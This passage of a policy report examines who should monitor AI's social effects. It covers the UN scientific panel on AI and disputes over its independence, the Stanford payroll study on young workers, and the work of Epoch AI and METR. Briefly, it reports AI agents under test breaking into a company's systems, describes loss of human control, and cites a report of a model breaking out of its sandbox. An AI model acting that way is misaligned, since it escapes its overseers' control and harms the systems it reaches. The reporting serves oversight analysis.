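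Both panels work quickly compared with similar bodies. According to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, the UN's biodiversity panel takes about three years to complete an assessment and its climate panel takes six or seven. Before the UN's AI panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that the panel's working groups publish a report, an update six months later, and special reports whenever events required them. The panel has so far done something similar by issuing thematic briefs, which it may publish whenever it thinks necessary.

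The first brief appeared on 21 September 2026. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced its assessment of the breach in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Researchers had long named three conditions for it: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allow it. According to Bengio, all three had now been present together in a real system.

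The panel was careful to separate what the incident showed from what more capable agents might do later, and it did not predict a severe loss of control. It was less careful in the announcement, which states that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Oweke notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the panel released this one before editing was complete so that world leaders would have it when they met in New York. The panel's strongest language so far has therefore accompanied one of its least reviewed documents. Publishing quickly probably means less review, and a government facing the next incident may accept that. Even so, a panel that only synthesises must wait for somebody else to investigate before it can write such a brief.

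In July the panel had said that it planned briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of AI rules, among other things. Its first brief was instead about loss of control, a subject on which Bengio has campaigned for years. The breach was an obvious subject, and any sensible panel might have chosen it, but the choice will not reassure critics who suspect that the co-chair's interests set the agenda.

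Because Bengio is in charge of both panels, he can keep them from duplicating each other's work, and he knows which experts deliver their chapters on time. But his dual role also makes the panels' agreement weaker evidence than it appears. The UN panel cites the Safety Report for its account of the evidence dilemma and for its finding that existing ways of governing AI are fragmented, so the two documents are not fully independent sources on these points. The UN panel does have another co-chair and 38 other members, though, and Bengio could not have written its chapters on culture and child safety by himself.

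He also takes part in politics. In October 2026, he and about 400 other scientists called for an international body to oversee how companies contain advanced AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The UN panel is not allowed to recommend policy, but its members serve in a personal capacity, and nothing suggests that he broke a rule. A government that dislikes the proposal now has a reason, or at least an excuse, to treat the panel's findings as advocacy.

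### The dispute over independence

An outsider with access to the data can recalculate a statistical agency's published figure, but nobody can recalculate a judgement that 40 people reached in online meetings, so a panel's readers have to trust the people and the procedure. A week after the preliminary report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the panel had not yet earned that trust. They complained that outsiders had no means of finding out whether anyone had captured the panel, though they did not claim that anyone had.

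Tucker and colleagues give the panel's funding as one example. The panel's secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private American donor, for contributions that it says made the panel's work possible. It does not give the amounts or any conditions, or separate cash from help in kind, so readers can't tell whether Omidyar covered a small part of the budget or most of it. Tucker and colleagues find it awkward that a panel which warns about the concentration of AI in rich countries and firms depends on three rich countries and a fund built on technology wealth.

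The critics also have connections. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and the website that published the article has received grants from the Omidyar Network. A note under the article discloses both facts, and the critics are asking the panel to make roughly the same kind of disclosure.

The panel states in its FAQ that members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. It does not promise to publish these disclosures or explain who decides when a member should stay out of a discussion. Tucker and colleagues want full public declarations, a standing committee on conflicts and rules for when a member must withdraw. They point to the European Medicines Agency, which has a searchable database of its experts' declarations. A committee that works in private may not be enough. The UN's climate panel has such a committee,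 which found no conflicts among a group of authors in which a Guardian investigation reported 20 cases of concern, according to National Herald's *IPCC authors linked to Saudi Aramco, fossil fuel interests*.

Some panel members' interests are visible without a declaration. In June 2026 Oweke, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, noted that four of the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Based on the panel's *Panel Members* page, the four appear to be Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya; Joëlle Barral, who leads research at Google DeepMind; Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta; and Silvio Savarese, chief scientist at Salesforce and also a professor at Stanford.

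There is a reasonable case for including employees of these companies, because they know how developers build and test models, and a panel without them would make mistakes that an engineer could have caught. Four members out of 40 cannot outvote the rest, but they could have disproportionate influence on a technical paragraph that only a few members feel able to judge. Oweke adds that some of the firms have faced accusations of suppressing their own employees' research.

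A Russian company also has a stake. Andrei Neznamov, the member from Russia, is a managing director at Sberbank, the bank that developed the AI model GigaChat. In a favourable passage on open models, which anyone can download and adapt, the panel's report names GigaChat as a Russian contribution and calls Meta's Llama models powerful. Both are reasonable examples, and nothing suggests that Neznamov or Nickel asked for them, but readers should be able to find out whether they helped write the passage. At the February vote, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert whom Russia had nominated, presumably Neznamov.

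A third complaint is that the panel played down its disagreements. Its mandate is to document where scientists disagree as well as where they agree, but it presents its report as a "broad consensus" that no member "is expected to endorse" in every detail. Tucker and colleagues quote this as saying that no member does endorse every point, which is a stronger claim than the panel made. The panel does report some disputes in the research, noting that productivity forecasts diverge because they rest on different assumptions and that experts disagree about whether AI interfered in certain elections. But it does not say where its own 40 members disagreed, how many were on each side, or how they settled their disagreements.

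This is the most serious complaint for societal monitoring, because a monitor would most need data on the disputed questions. If 25 members thought AI was already reducing entry-level hiring and 15 did not, all of them could accept a sentence saying there was insufficient evidence. But a statistical agency deciding what to ask next year would learn much more from the two arguments and from what data would have changed each side's mind.

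Tucker and colleagues also ask why the report gives so much space to the most advanced models and to catastrophic risk, and less to the everyday harms of systems already in use. They suspect that the emphasis reflects what the panel's most prominent members study, though they do not question anyone's integrity. They also object that the panel warns about developers assessing themselves while relying on evidence from developers or people close to them. One example is METR's estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles every few months. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, so the objection is a little unfair, although METR often depends on developers for early access to models. A panel that may only synthesise existing evidence has to use what is available, and much of the early evidence comes from the companies. The panel could still state who produced each finding,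 which would take very little effort.

### The secretariat and the panel's defences

The argument about the secretariat goes back to the negotiations over the resolution. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel ran itself and a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries fiercely opposed any government influence. Both sides agreed that technology companies should have no influence. Governments also wanted to protect the panel from the UN itself, whose agencies compete for donors' money and for responsibility over AI. They therefore hoped to draw on a group of UN agencies for the secretariat rather than give it to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

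Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, coordinates the panel's secretariat together with that same office, and other agencies lend staff. Tucker and colleagues object that the office has its own policy mandate, and they want a firewall between it and the scientists. Two of the office's officials also handle the secretariat's fundraising and logistics, including the panel's meetings.

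The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has several defences against outside influence. Its members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments, and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The three people who helped edit and draft the report work for the United Nations University, but they answer to the panel on matters of substance. In September the panel repeated that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work and that nobody at the UN reviews or approves its findings. This largely answers whether governments might filter the text, as they do the summaries of climate reports, a question Tucker and colleagues had left open in July.

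These protections have gaps. The reporting line for drafting staff does not cover the nine rapporteurs, who came from UN bodies such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, both of which have AI programmes to promote. A promise to refuse instructions also does little to counter a member's existing sympathies. Yutaka Matsuo, for example, chairs the Japanese government's expert committee on AI strategy, and Japan is one of the panel's donors. Even if no one instructs him, readers may wonder how he would approach a finding that criticised Japanese policy.

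The panel has also reached some conclusions that its hosts would welcome. In July it described a UN-based platform as a "promising option" for continuous talks between governments, scientists and developers. Another article in Tech Policy Press discusses the panel's proposal for a Global AI Fund that the UN would help run. The members may well have arrived at these ideas independently, since the UN is the one place where nearly every government already has a seat, but a firewall would make that easier to believe. It would also help if the panel explained how such suggestions fit a mandate that forbids it to prescribe policy.

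On 25 September, the newspaper article *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) made the more damaging allegation that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses. The panel's own documents confirm that a private fund with roots in the technology industry helped pay for its work, but the panel has not published the amount. Its report, membership page and FAQ do not show that any donor influenced a finding, and they contain no admission of a conflict. The word "Conflicts" in the headline could mean that a UN official agreed that members have interests to manage, or that those interests affected the report, which would be a much larger concession.

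On the public evidence, the panel is better protected from governments than from companies and donors. No state can edit its text, and a member who offends her own government keeps her seat until her term ends. Its main protection against private influence is its members' disclosures, which the public can't read. The panel could publish them, along with its donors' contributions, without the General Assembly's approval. The resolution left the rules of procedure so vague that, as Oweke explains, the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to work them out themselves. That was careless of the governments, but it lets the panel adopt strict rules.

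### What a panel could do for a data series

A panel could be most useful to a monitor by working alongside the bodies that collect data. It might request a short list of indicators every year, such as use of chatbots for emotional support or hiring of people under 25, and explain how to word the questions so that answers from Brazil and Korea are comparable. Statistical agencies would decide whether to ask them. The panel would then interpret the results in its annual report, say which changes were probably real, and identify countries that had stopped answering.

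The panel already publishes a list of evidence gaps, so this would stretch its mandate only slightly. Telling governments which survey to run might count as prescribing policy, but telling them that nobody can answer a question without a survey surely does not. A published list would also make neglect visible, because journalists could ask finance ministers why they had not paid to fill a gap that appeared three years in a row.

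The UN panel would be a poor place to keep the data themselves, because its 40 members all serve the same term, from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. Unless the Assembly reappoints some of them, everyone who remembers why the panel chose a particular indicator will leave on the same day. If the annual report is still due in late spring or summer, their successors will have a few months to write it, much as the first members did.

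## The case for universities and nonprofits

The Stanford payroll study first appeared in August 2025, and no minister or committee of delegates had to approve its subject. In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), which Erik Brynjolfsson directs, turned the study into a public series with monthly updates. On 12 August it released results covering payrolls up to June. The Census Bureau, by comparison, got answers to its extra AI questions about a year after they were approved.

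Speed is the most obvious argument for putting a university or nonprofit in charge of monitoring. Such a group can start once it has an idea, some data and money for salaries. It can hire a labour economist or a specialist in computer chips without creating a civil service post, and it can publish its methods in enough detail for rivals to challenge them. It can also criticise a government and a developer in the same report, which a safety institute might hesitate to do if it answers to a minister and relies on companies for access to their models.

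### Tenure, boards and grants

Universities and nonprofits are independent in different ways. A university can't easily dismiss a tenured professor for an unwelcome finding, even one that annoys a donor or a senator. But few of the people who do the research have tenure. Brynjolfsson, a professor, wrote the payroll study with Bharat Chandar, a postdoctoral fellow, and Ruyu Chen, a research scientist. Jobs like Chandar's and Chen's usually depend on contracts and grants.

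Academics also advance mainly by publishing new results, so a young economist gains little from updating an old one every month. To deal with this, the Stanford lab employs a research manager to turn its scholars' work into regular measures, a sensible arrangement as long as someone funds the post.

A nonprofit's board and director can move half the staff to a new problem within a week. Its researchers don't have to teach or wait for a journal, so they can correct a figure on the day they find the mistake. But nobody has tenure, and peer review is optional. People also tend to join AI nonprofits because they believe AI will be very important or very dangerous, so they may be slower to notice evidence that it is neither.

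### The Stanford AI Index

The best-known university effort is the AI Index, which the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI has published since 2017. The ninth edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), has nearly 400 pages on subjects from patents and data centres to medicine, schools and public opinion.

The editors mostly compile results from published studies and tests, along with data from outside organisations such as LinkedIn, the consultancy McKinsey, the job-advertisement firm Lightcast and the nonprofit Epoch AI. They put the charts and the public data online so that readers can check or redraw a graph.

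An organisation that compiles other people's data also adopts their definitions, which can confuse people when figures based on different definitions are quoted together. The report puts adoption of AI by organisations at 88 percent, while the Census Bureau's broadest question has never produced a figure above about 25 percent for American employers. The report also states that generative AI reached 53 percent of the population within three years, yet it ranks the United States 24th in the world with 28.3 percent. Both figures may be sound, but with only 23 countries ranked above the United States, the 53 percent can hardly be a world average on the same measure.

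Five of the 18 people on the Index's steering committee list company affiliations (Anthropic, Google, Salesforce, AI21 Labs and JPMorgan Chase). The Anthropic member is Jack Clark, who co-wrote the 2021 proposal for government monitoring. The committee also includes Virginia Dignum, who criticised the UN panel's independence, and Vipin Kumar, who sits on that panel. Some overlap is inevitable in a young field, but it means that agreement between institutions may be weaker evidence than it looks. For example, the Index reports that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20 percent since 2024. The three people who wrote the payroll study all contributed to that chapter, so the chapter should not count as a second opinion on their work.

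### Following young workers through the payroll

ADP runs payrolls for firms that employ more than 26 million people in the United States. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used only the firms that appear in its records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, a sample of between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. Keeping the same firms throughout prevents a new ADP client's staff from being counted as new hires, but it also leaves out firms that opened or closed in those years. Job titles were missing for roughly 30 percent of the sample, and where possible the team used the same worker's title from another month.

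They then ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do, using published ratings made with OpenAI's GPT-4, and divided them into five groups. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed group, and stock clerks are in the second least exposed.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups fell 19 percent behind their employment in the other three. On the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in the data to July 2025. The 16 percent in an earlier version of the study came from a calculation that adjusted for shocks to each firm, so it isn't directly comparable with the 19 percent.

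The study found nothing comparable among older workers. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent. Employment rose by about 6 percent across the whole sample and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The study's first finding is that there was no sign of widespread job loss, so it should not be cited as proof of mass unemployment.

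The team used data from Anthropic to distinguish jobs that AI automates from jobs where it assists. Anthropic classifies requests to its Claude models by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. The link between automation and falling employment was strongest among the youngest workers and weakened steadily with age. Base pay hardly changed with exposure to AI, though the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

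### Interest rates, remote work and other suspects

Two Google economists, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), disputed the diagnosis in *Looking for the Ladder*. They argued that companies could not have reorganised their work around a chatbot within six months of its launch, yet almost half of the fall among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. They also examined 238 million American job advertisements and found that vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates.

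They also pointed out that a general hiring freeze can look as if it affects only young workers. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and stops hiring for a year without dismissing anyone, the 22-to-25 group shrinks by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Every older group loses its oldest members but gains people from the group below, so it stays the same size.

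The Stanford team replied that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. They said it also appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where the ageing effect should differ less between exposed and unexposed work. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed the result. Their sensitivity measure comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects goods industries, so it may miss part of what happened to office work in 2022.

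*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) blames remote work for the fall in junior hiring. New recruits who work from home are harder to supervise and learn more slowly, which makes experienced applicants more attractive. The jobs that people can do from home are also largely the jobs that AI can help with, so a study that measures only AI exposure may attribute the effects of remote work to AI. Lambert and Schindler used data on 243 million hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they compared occupations two standard deviations apart in exposure, each kind of exposure, taken alone, predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of hiring by 2025. When they included both kinds, the remote-work effect remained and the AI effect shrank sharply, often to something indistinguishable from zero.

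Brynjolfsson and colleagues then followed the same method as closely as they could on the ADP records and got the opposite result. The AI effect grew when they added remote work, and the remote-work effect no longer pointed to fewer junior hires. The two teams used different samples and defined "junior" differently, one by the role and work history on a résumé and the other by age. Until someone applies both definitions to the same workers, an outsider has little basis for choosing between the two results. Both explanations may also be right. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, an article in the newsletter Forked Lightning, argues that the pandemic split junior office jobs into routine pieces that machines could later read and take over.

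Adjusting for education weakens the Stanford result the most. The table shows how much more slowly young people's employment grew in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth, after each adjustment. It uses data from firms with records back to 2018.

| Adjustment | Difference in growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
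| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

*Source: Brynjolfsson and colleagues*

The last figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. It isn't obvious which row to believe. If the pandemic damaged the education of recent graduates, adjusting for education removes an effect that AI didn't cause. But if AI is good at exactly what colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

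Some of the later decline could also be a return to normal after the pandemic, since exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020 and then fell back. But the team calculates that the relative position of young workers in those jobs had returned to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022 and has since dropped about 17 points below it. The end of the boom alone would not explain that further drop.

Other economists see a "low-hire, low-fire" economy, in which firms keep their current staff but hire few new people. According to Higher Ed Dive, William Rodgers and Alice Kassens take this view but attribute roughly a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills.

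The ADP sample also has too many large firms and too many workers in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where the true gap could have been zero. The gaps were similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differed mainly in education, health and public administration, partly because the Bureau had changed how it weights the survey.

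Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) disclose most of these weaknesses in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. An appendix to the full study contains a more awkward one. When the team reran its original within-firm test on improved data, the estimated decline for the most exposed fifth shrank from about 11 percent to about 5 percent and was no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the next fifth held up, at about 12 percent. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, the declines became significant only in 2024 with the broadest set of adjustments, and earlier ones probably had other causes. This concedes much of the Google economists' point about timing.

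The most useful outside check comes from government records. In *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, Lee Tucker (2026) used data matching employers with their employees and found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 percent over ten quarters in the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI, mainly because firms hired fewer people that age. He estimated that interest rates might explain up to a quarter of the relative decline. His data avoid the bias that comes from covering only ADP's clients. But they sort workers by industry, so an accountant and a janitor at the same bank are counted as equally exposed.

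Taken together, this is strong evidence that young people are finding it harder to enter office jobs exposed to AI, and moderate evidence that AI is one reason. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of the difficulty is due to AI.

### How Epoch AI estimates what companies don't publish

Payroll data show AI's effects on workers, while Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, mostly measures what goes into AI, including the total number of arithmetic operations used to train each model. That total is a rough guide to a model's cost and ability.

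If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it learned from, the computation used to train it is easy to estimate. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word). Meta disclosed that its 2024 model Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers together, then by six, gives roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

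The total can be checked against the hardware used. Meta reported about 30.8 million hours of work by Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can perform at most about 990 trillion operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Assuming they achieved 40 percent of that maximum, the total is about 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations, 16 percent more than the other method gave. Assuming 30 percent would give 3.3 × 10²⁵, and 50 percent 5.5 × 10²⁵. The total for this model is therefore probably right to well within a factor of two.

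Few leading developers now publish their models' parameter counts or the size of their training data. Stanford HAI reports that companies increasingly withhold both, and that the most capable models are also the least transparent. Epoch then has to estimate training compute from clues such as the number of chips a company owns, how long it seems to have trained the model, or how the model scores beside others whose training is better known. Errors in these inputs multiply. If the number of chips, the training time and the efficiency could each be wrong by a factor of 1.5, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 3.4 in the worst case, though independent errors would usually cancel in part. Epoch labels its estimates by how confident it is in them, and readers need the label to judge how far to trust the number.

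Such errors matter less for tracking trends than for comparing two companies. The AI Index estimates that the computing power behind notable models has grown roughly 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, an error of a factor of two equals about seven months of growth. The greater danger is a bias that changes over time, which could happen if companies become more secretive while their methods become more efficient.

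Epoch's researchers study data centres by combining satellite images with building permits and company announcements. Almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building indicates how much power the site can handle. The researchers can then estimate the number of chips from the power and the likely type of chip. But a photograph can't show whether the halls are full, or whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The estimate is still useful to a town that wants to know how much electricity a new data centre may need.

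Epoch also tracks capabilities by combining many tests into one index. Its statistical model estimates the tests' difficulty and the AI models' ability together, so an AI model's score rises more when it passes a test that most others fail. This lets Epoch compare models that never took the same tests. The index depends on which tests exist, and most of them cover mathematics, coding and reasoning. Epoch helped create one of the hardest, FrontierMath, with funding from OpenAI.

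A monitor can use these series to judge when to expect changes and where to look for them, but none of the series measures an effect on society. Computing power could triple, for example, while hiring stayed the same.

### METR and the Forecasting Research Institute

METR, the nonprofit whose estimates the UN panel used, measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. It records how long skilled people take over tasks, mostly in software, then has AI agents attempt them and fits a curve to their successes and failures. An agent's "time horizon" is how long a task takes a skilled person when the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon completes about half the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may need only minutes to do so.

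A measure in hours is easier for a minister to understand than a test score, but the tasks are better defined than most jobs. They have clear goals, can usually be scored automatically, and don't involve a client who changes the requirements partway through. The available tasks can also be too short to test the best agents.

METR has also published an experiment on people, in July 2025, in which 16 experienced programmers did some of their own tasks with AI and others without it. They took 19 percent longer with AI, yet believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools have since improved so much that the slowdown is out of date. But because the programmers misjudged their own speed, measuring productivity by asking workers how much time AI saves them may still be unreliable.

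The Forecasting Research Institute asks panels of specialists and people with a record of accurate forecasts to estimate the probability of events whose outcomes can be checked later. Asking the same panel again shows whether informed opinion is changing, and the outcomes eventually show who was right. These forecasts measure expectations, which can be badly wrong. They can also depend on who is asked. According to the AI Index, 73 percent of experts expect AI to improve how people do their jobs, compared with only 23 percent of the public.

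### No right to the data, and few hands

None of these groups can require anyone to answer their questions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have ADP's records under an agreement, and ADP may review their paper to keep confidential information out of it. ADP also removes the firms' names, so the team can't tell which ones bought AI products. The study therefore relies on exposure to AI instead of adoption, a weakness that the Google economists and Lambert and Schindler both criticized. A statistical agency could in principle link a firm's AI adoption to its payroll and its workers' ages without asking ADP.

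No one assigns these groups their subjects. Economists study employment because they have payroll data and journals will publish the results, while METR studies software partly because computers can grade the answers. The AI Index's new chapter on science came from a collaboration with Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. A subject without a willing partner could have waited longer for a chapter. No one has to measure how AI affects loneliness among elderly people if no researcher is interested and no foundation offers a grant.

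The available data introduce a similar bias. A huge data centre is visible from space, but a small firm that stops hiring a freelance translator leaves almost no trace. The translator would not be in the ADP sample either, because it covers only employees. A group can add surveys and interviews, as universities often do, but these cost more than analysing existing records and run into the same reluctance to respond that statistical agencies face.

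The teams are small, too. The AI Index lists seven staff and student researchers, led by an editor and a research manager, for a global report. They depend on a long list of contributors to catch mistakes. If two of the seven left, the next edition would probably cover less, whereas the Census Bureau could fill a similar gap with people from another survey.

Supporters answer most of these complaints by pointing to competition. In the dispute over young workers, for example, critics improved the study. Iscenko and Curto Millet suggested the interest-rate data that the Stanford team used to test their objection, and Lambert and Schindler shared their measure of remote work. A single official monitor might have defended its first estimate for longer. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers' hiring in the United States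 and Britain.

Open data let outsiders check part of this research. Anyone can download the monthly results behind the Canaries dashboard, and the team will supply its code on request. But the payroll records are closed, so an outsider can check how the team drew its conclusions from the published totals, but not the totals themselves. Tucker's study avoided this problem by testing the same idea on different records, which is slower but probably better, since it would also expose a flaw in the ADP sample. His analysis ran to the middle of 2025, while Stanford's August release ran to June 2026.

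Competition also produces conflicting numbers. The AI Index counted 362 AI incidents in 2025, about one a day, while the OECD's news monitor finds at least ten incidents and hazards a day. Each group can explain how it counts, but no one is responsible for reconciling the counts or telling the public which to use.

The hardest objection to answer is that universities and nonprofits aren't accountable to the public. Voters can't remove the director of Epoch AI or the steering committee of the AI Index, and a legislature that wanted a particular figure every year would have to request it or offer a contract. Researchers answer to their peers, who are good at finding a faulty regression but have no particular reason to complain when a useful data series stops. A group could accept more public control, for instance by letting an outside board with members from unions, schools and local government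 choose some of its indicators. It would lose a little of the freedom that lets it move quickly, but it would learn sooner how AI is affecting people such as translators.

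## Whether data given voluntarily is enough

The Stanford economists can track young workers because ADP agrees to share its payroll records, and Britain's AI Security Institute can test a model before release because the developer agrees to provide it. A monitor of AI's social effects would rely on such agreements even more, because developers hold the main records of what people do with chatbots. Supporters of voluntary access say it provides richer data than a law could, and sooner. Critics reply that a company sharing data voluntarily can decide what outsiders see and can stop sharing it.

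### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Officials can only demand records that they know exist. A company that wants to help can point researchers to the useful records, explain the odd ones and let them question its staff. In 2026 Anthropic did this for METR, the nonprofit that measures AI by the length of the tasks it completes. METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether AI was speeding up AI development (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Its researchers saw test scores for unreleased models and data on computing power and staffing. They also interviewed roughly 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

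METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main estimate from test scores was 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could still have argued that, apart from one jump, the pace had hardly changed. A law could require developers to report scores for unreleased models, but its drafters would have to know in advance that those scores mattered.

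Voluntary access can also be fast. A week after Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in 2026, the UK government warned business leaders in an open letter that the model was better at cyberattacks than any the AI Security Institute had tested before. One of the institute's computer scientists says in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that companies try to fix the problems it tells them about and report back. A company that answers a legal demand through its lawyers may instead send the minimum and explain nothing.

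Critics worry most about results that developers don't publish. Suppose a developer measures signs of emotional dependence in ten countries and publishes results only for the four where those signs are declining. Every published figure is correct, but a reader would think dependence was declining when in most of the countries it wasn't. Nobody outside the developer would know that the other six results exist, whereas a statistical agency knows how many firms failed to return its questionnaire. The developer also has the strongest reason to stop sharing data when the results get worse, which is when a monitor needs them most.

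METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also supports the critics. It discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

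His reasons are plausible, but the missing evidence matters because the estimate changes so much with the method and the models included. According to Lorica, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR did negotiate the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know that something is missing, which they wouldn't in the example of the ten countries.

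### Britain's access in September and October 2026

In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the AI Security Institute was one of only a handful of organisations that had received Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic launched the next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September without giving it to the institute. It was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

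Anthropic confirmed that the model was available only to a set of American organisations, as did the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

Anthropic's reasons are less clear. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a Financial Times report, citing unnamed people, that the decision caused concern in the British government. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. However, tbreak, a technology site in the United Arab Emirates, cited the launch announcement as saying that Anthropic was coordinating with the US government to widen access, including to partners abroad. This suggests that the US government had some say in who received the model, but not that it told Anthropic to exclude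 Britain.

Later in September, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold their newest models from the institute until American officials had tested them. Politico cited two anonymous sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The official said the government wanted to secure American systems first and had followed this policy for every new frontier model. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* attributes the reported request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Neither company responded when ITPro asked them to confirm the request.

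The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said on the record that the institute was testing "the latest generation of models". He said the government had been working with Washington and the developers "to retain access", according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. He named only one model, Gemini 4 Argon, and its maker, Google, was not one of the two companies in Politico's report. The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. That wider loss is therefore less certain than the gap over Mythos 5.1.

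Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The arrangement continued for the next release, with the institute testing the model behind Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic launched it in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

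The episode supports the critics' claim that access can stop, but if Politico's sources are right, the companies' own government stopped it. A British law requiring access would then have forced the companies to choose between two governments, and they might well have obeyed their own. Supporters of cooperation can also point out that diplomacy ended the dispute within weeks, while a court case could have lasted until the models were out of date.

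The institute could have continued its surveys and persuasion experiments regardless, but a monitor that relied on developers' usage records would be in a weaker position. The institute had a minister to argue for it and standing agreements with the companies, while most researchers who want usage records have neither.

### What developers publish about their own effects

The Anthropic Economic Index is the most regular of these publications. Anthropic began it in February 2025 with *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2025), which analysed more than four million conversations with Claude. A Claude model, with no person reading the conversations, matched each one to the closest item in a US Labor Department database of the tasks in each occupation. For example, a request to fix a faulty program counted towards software development. Coding and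 writing together made up nearly half of all use.

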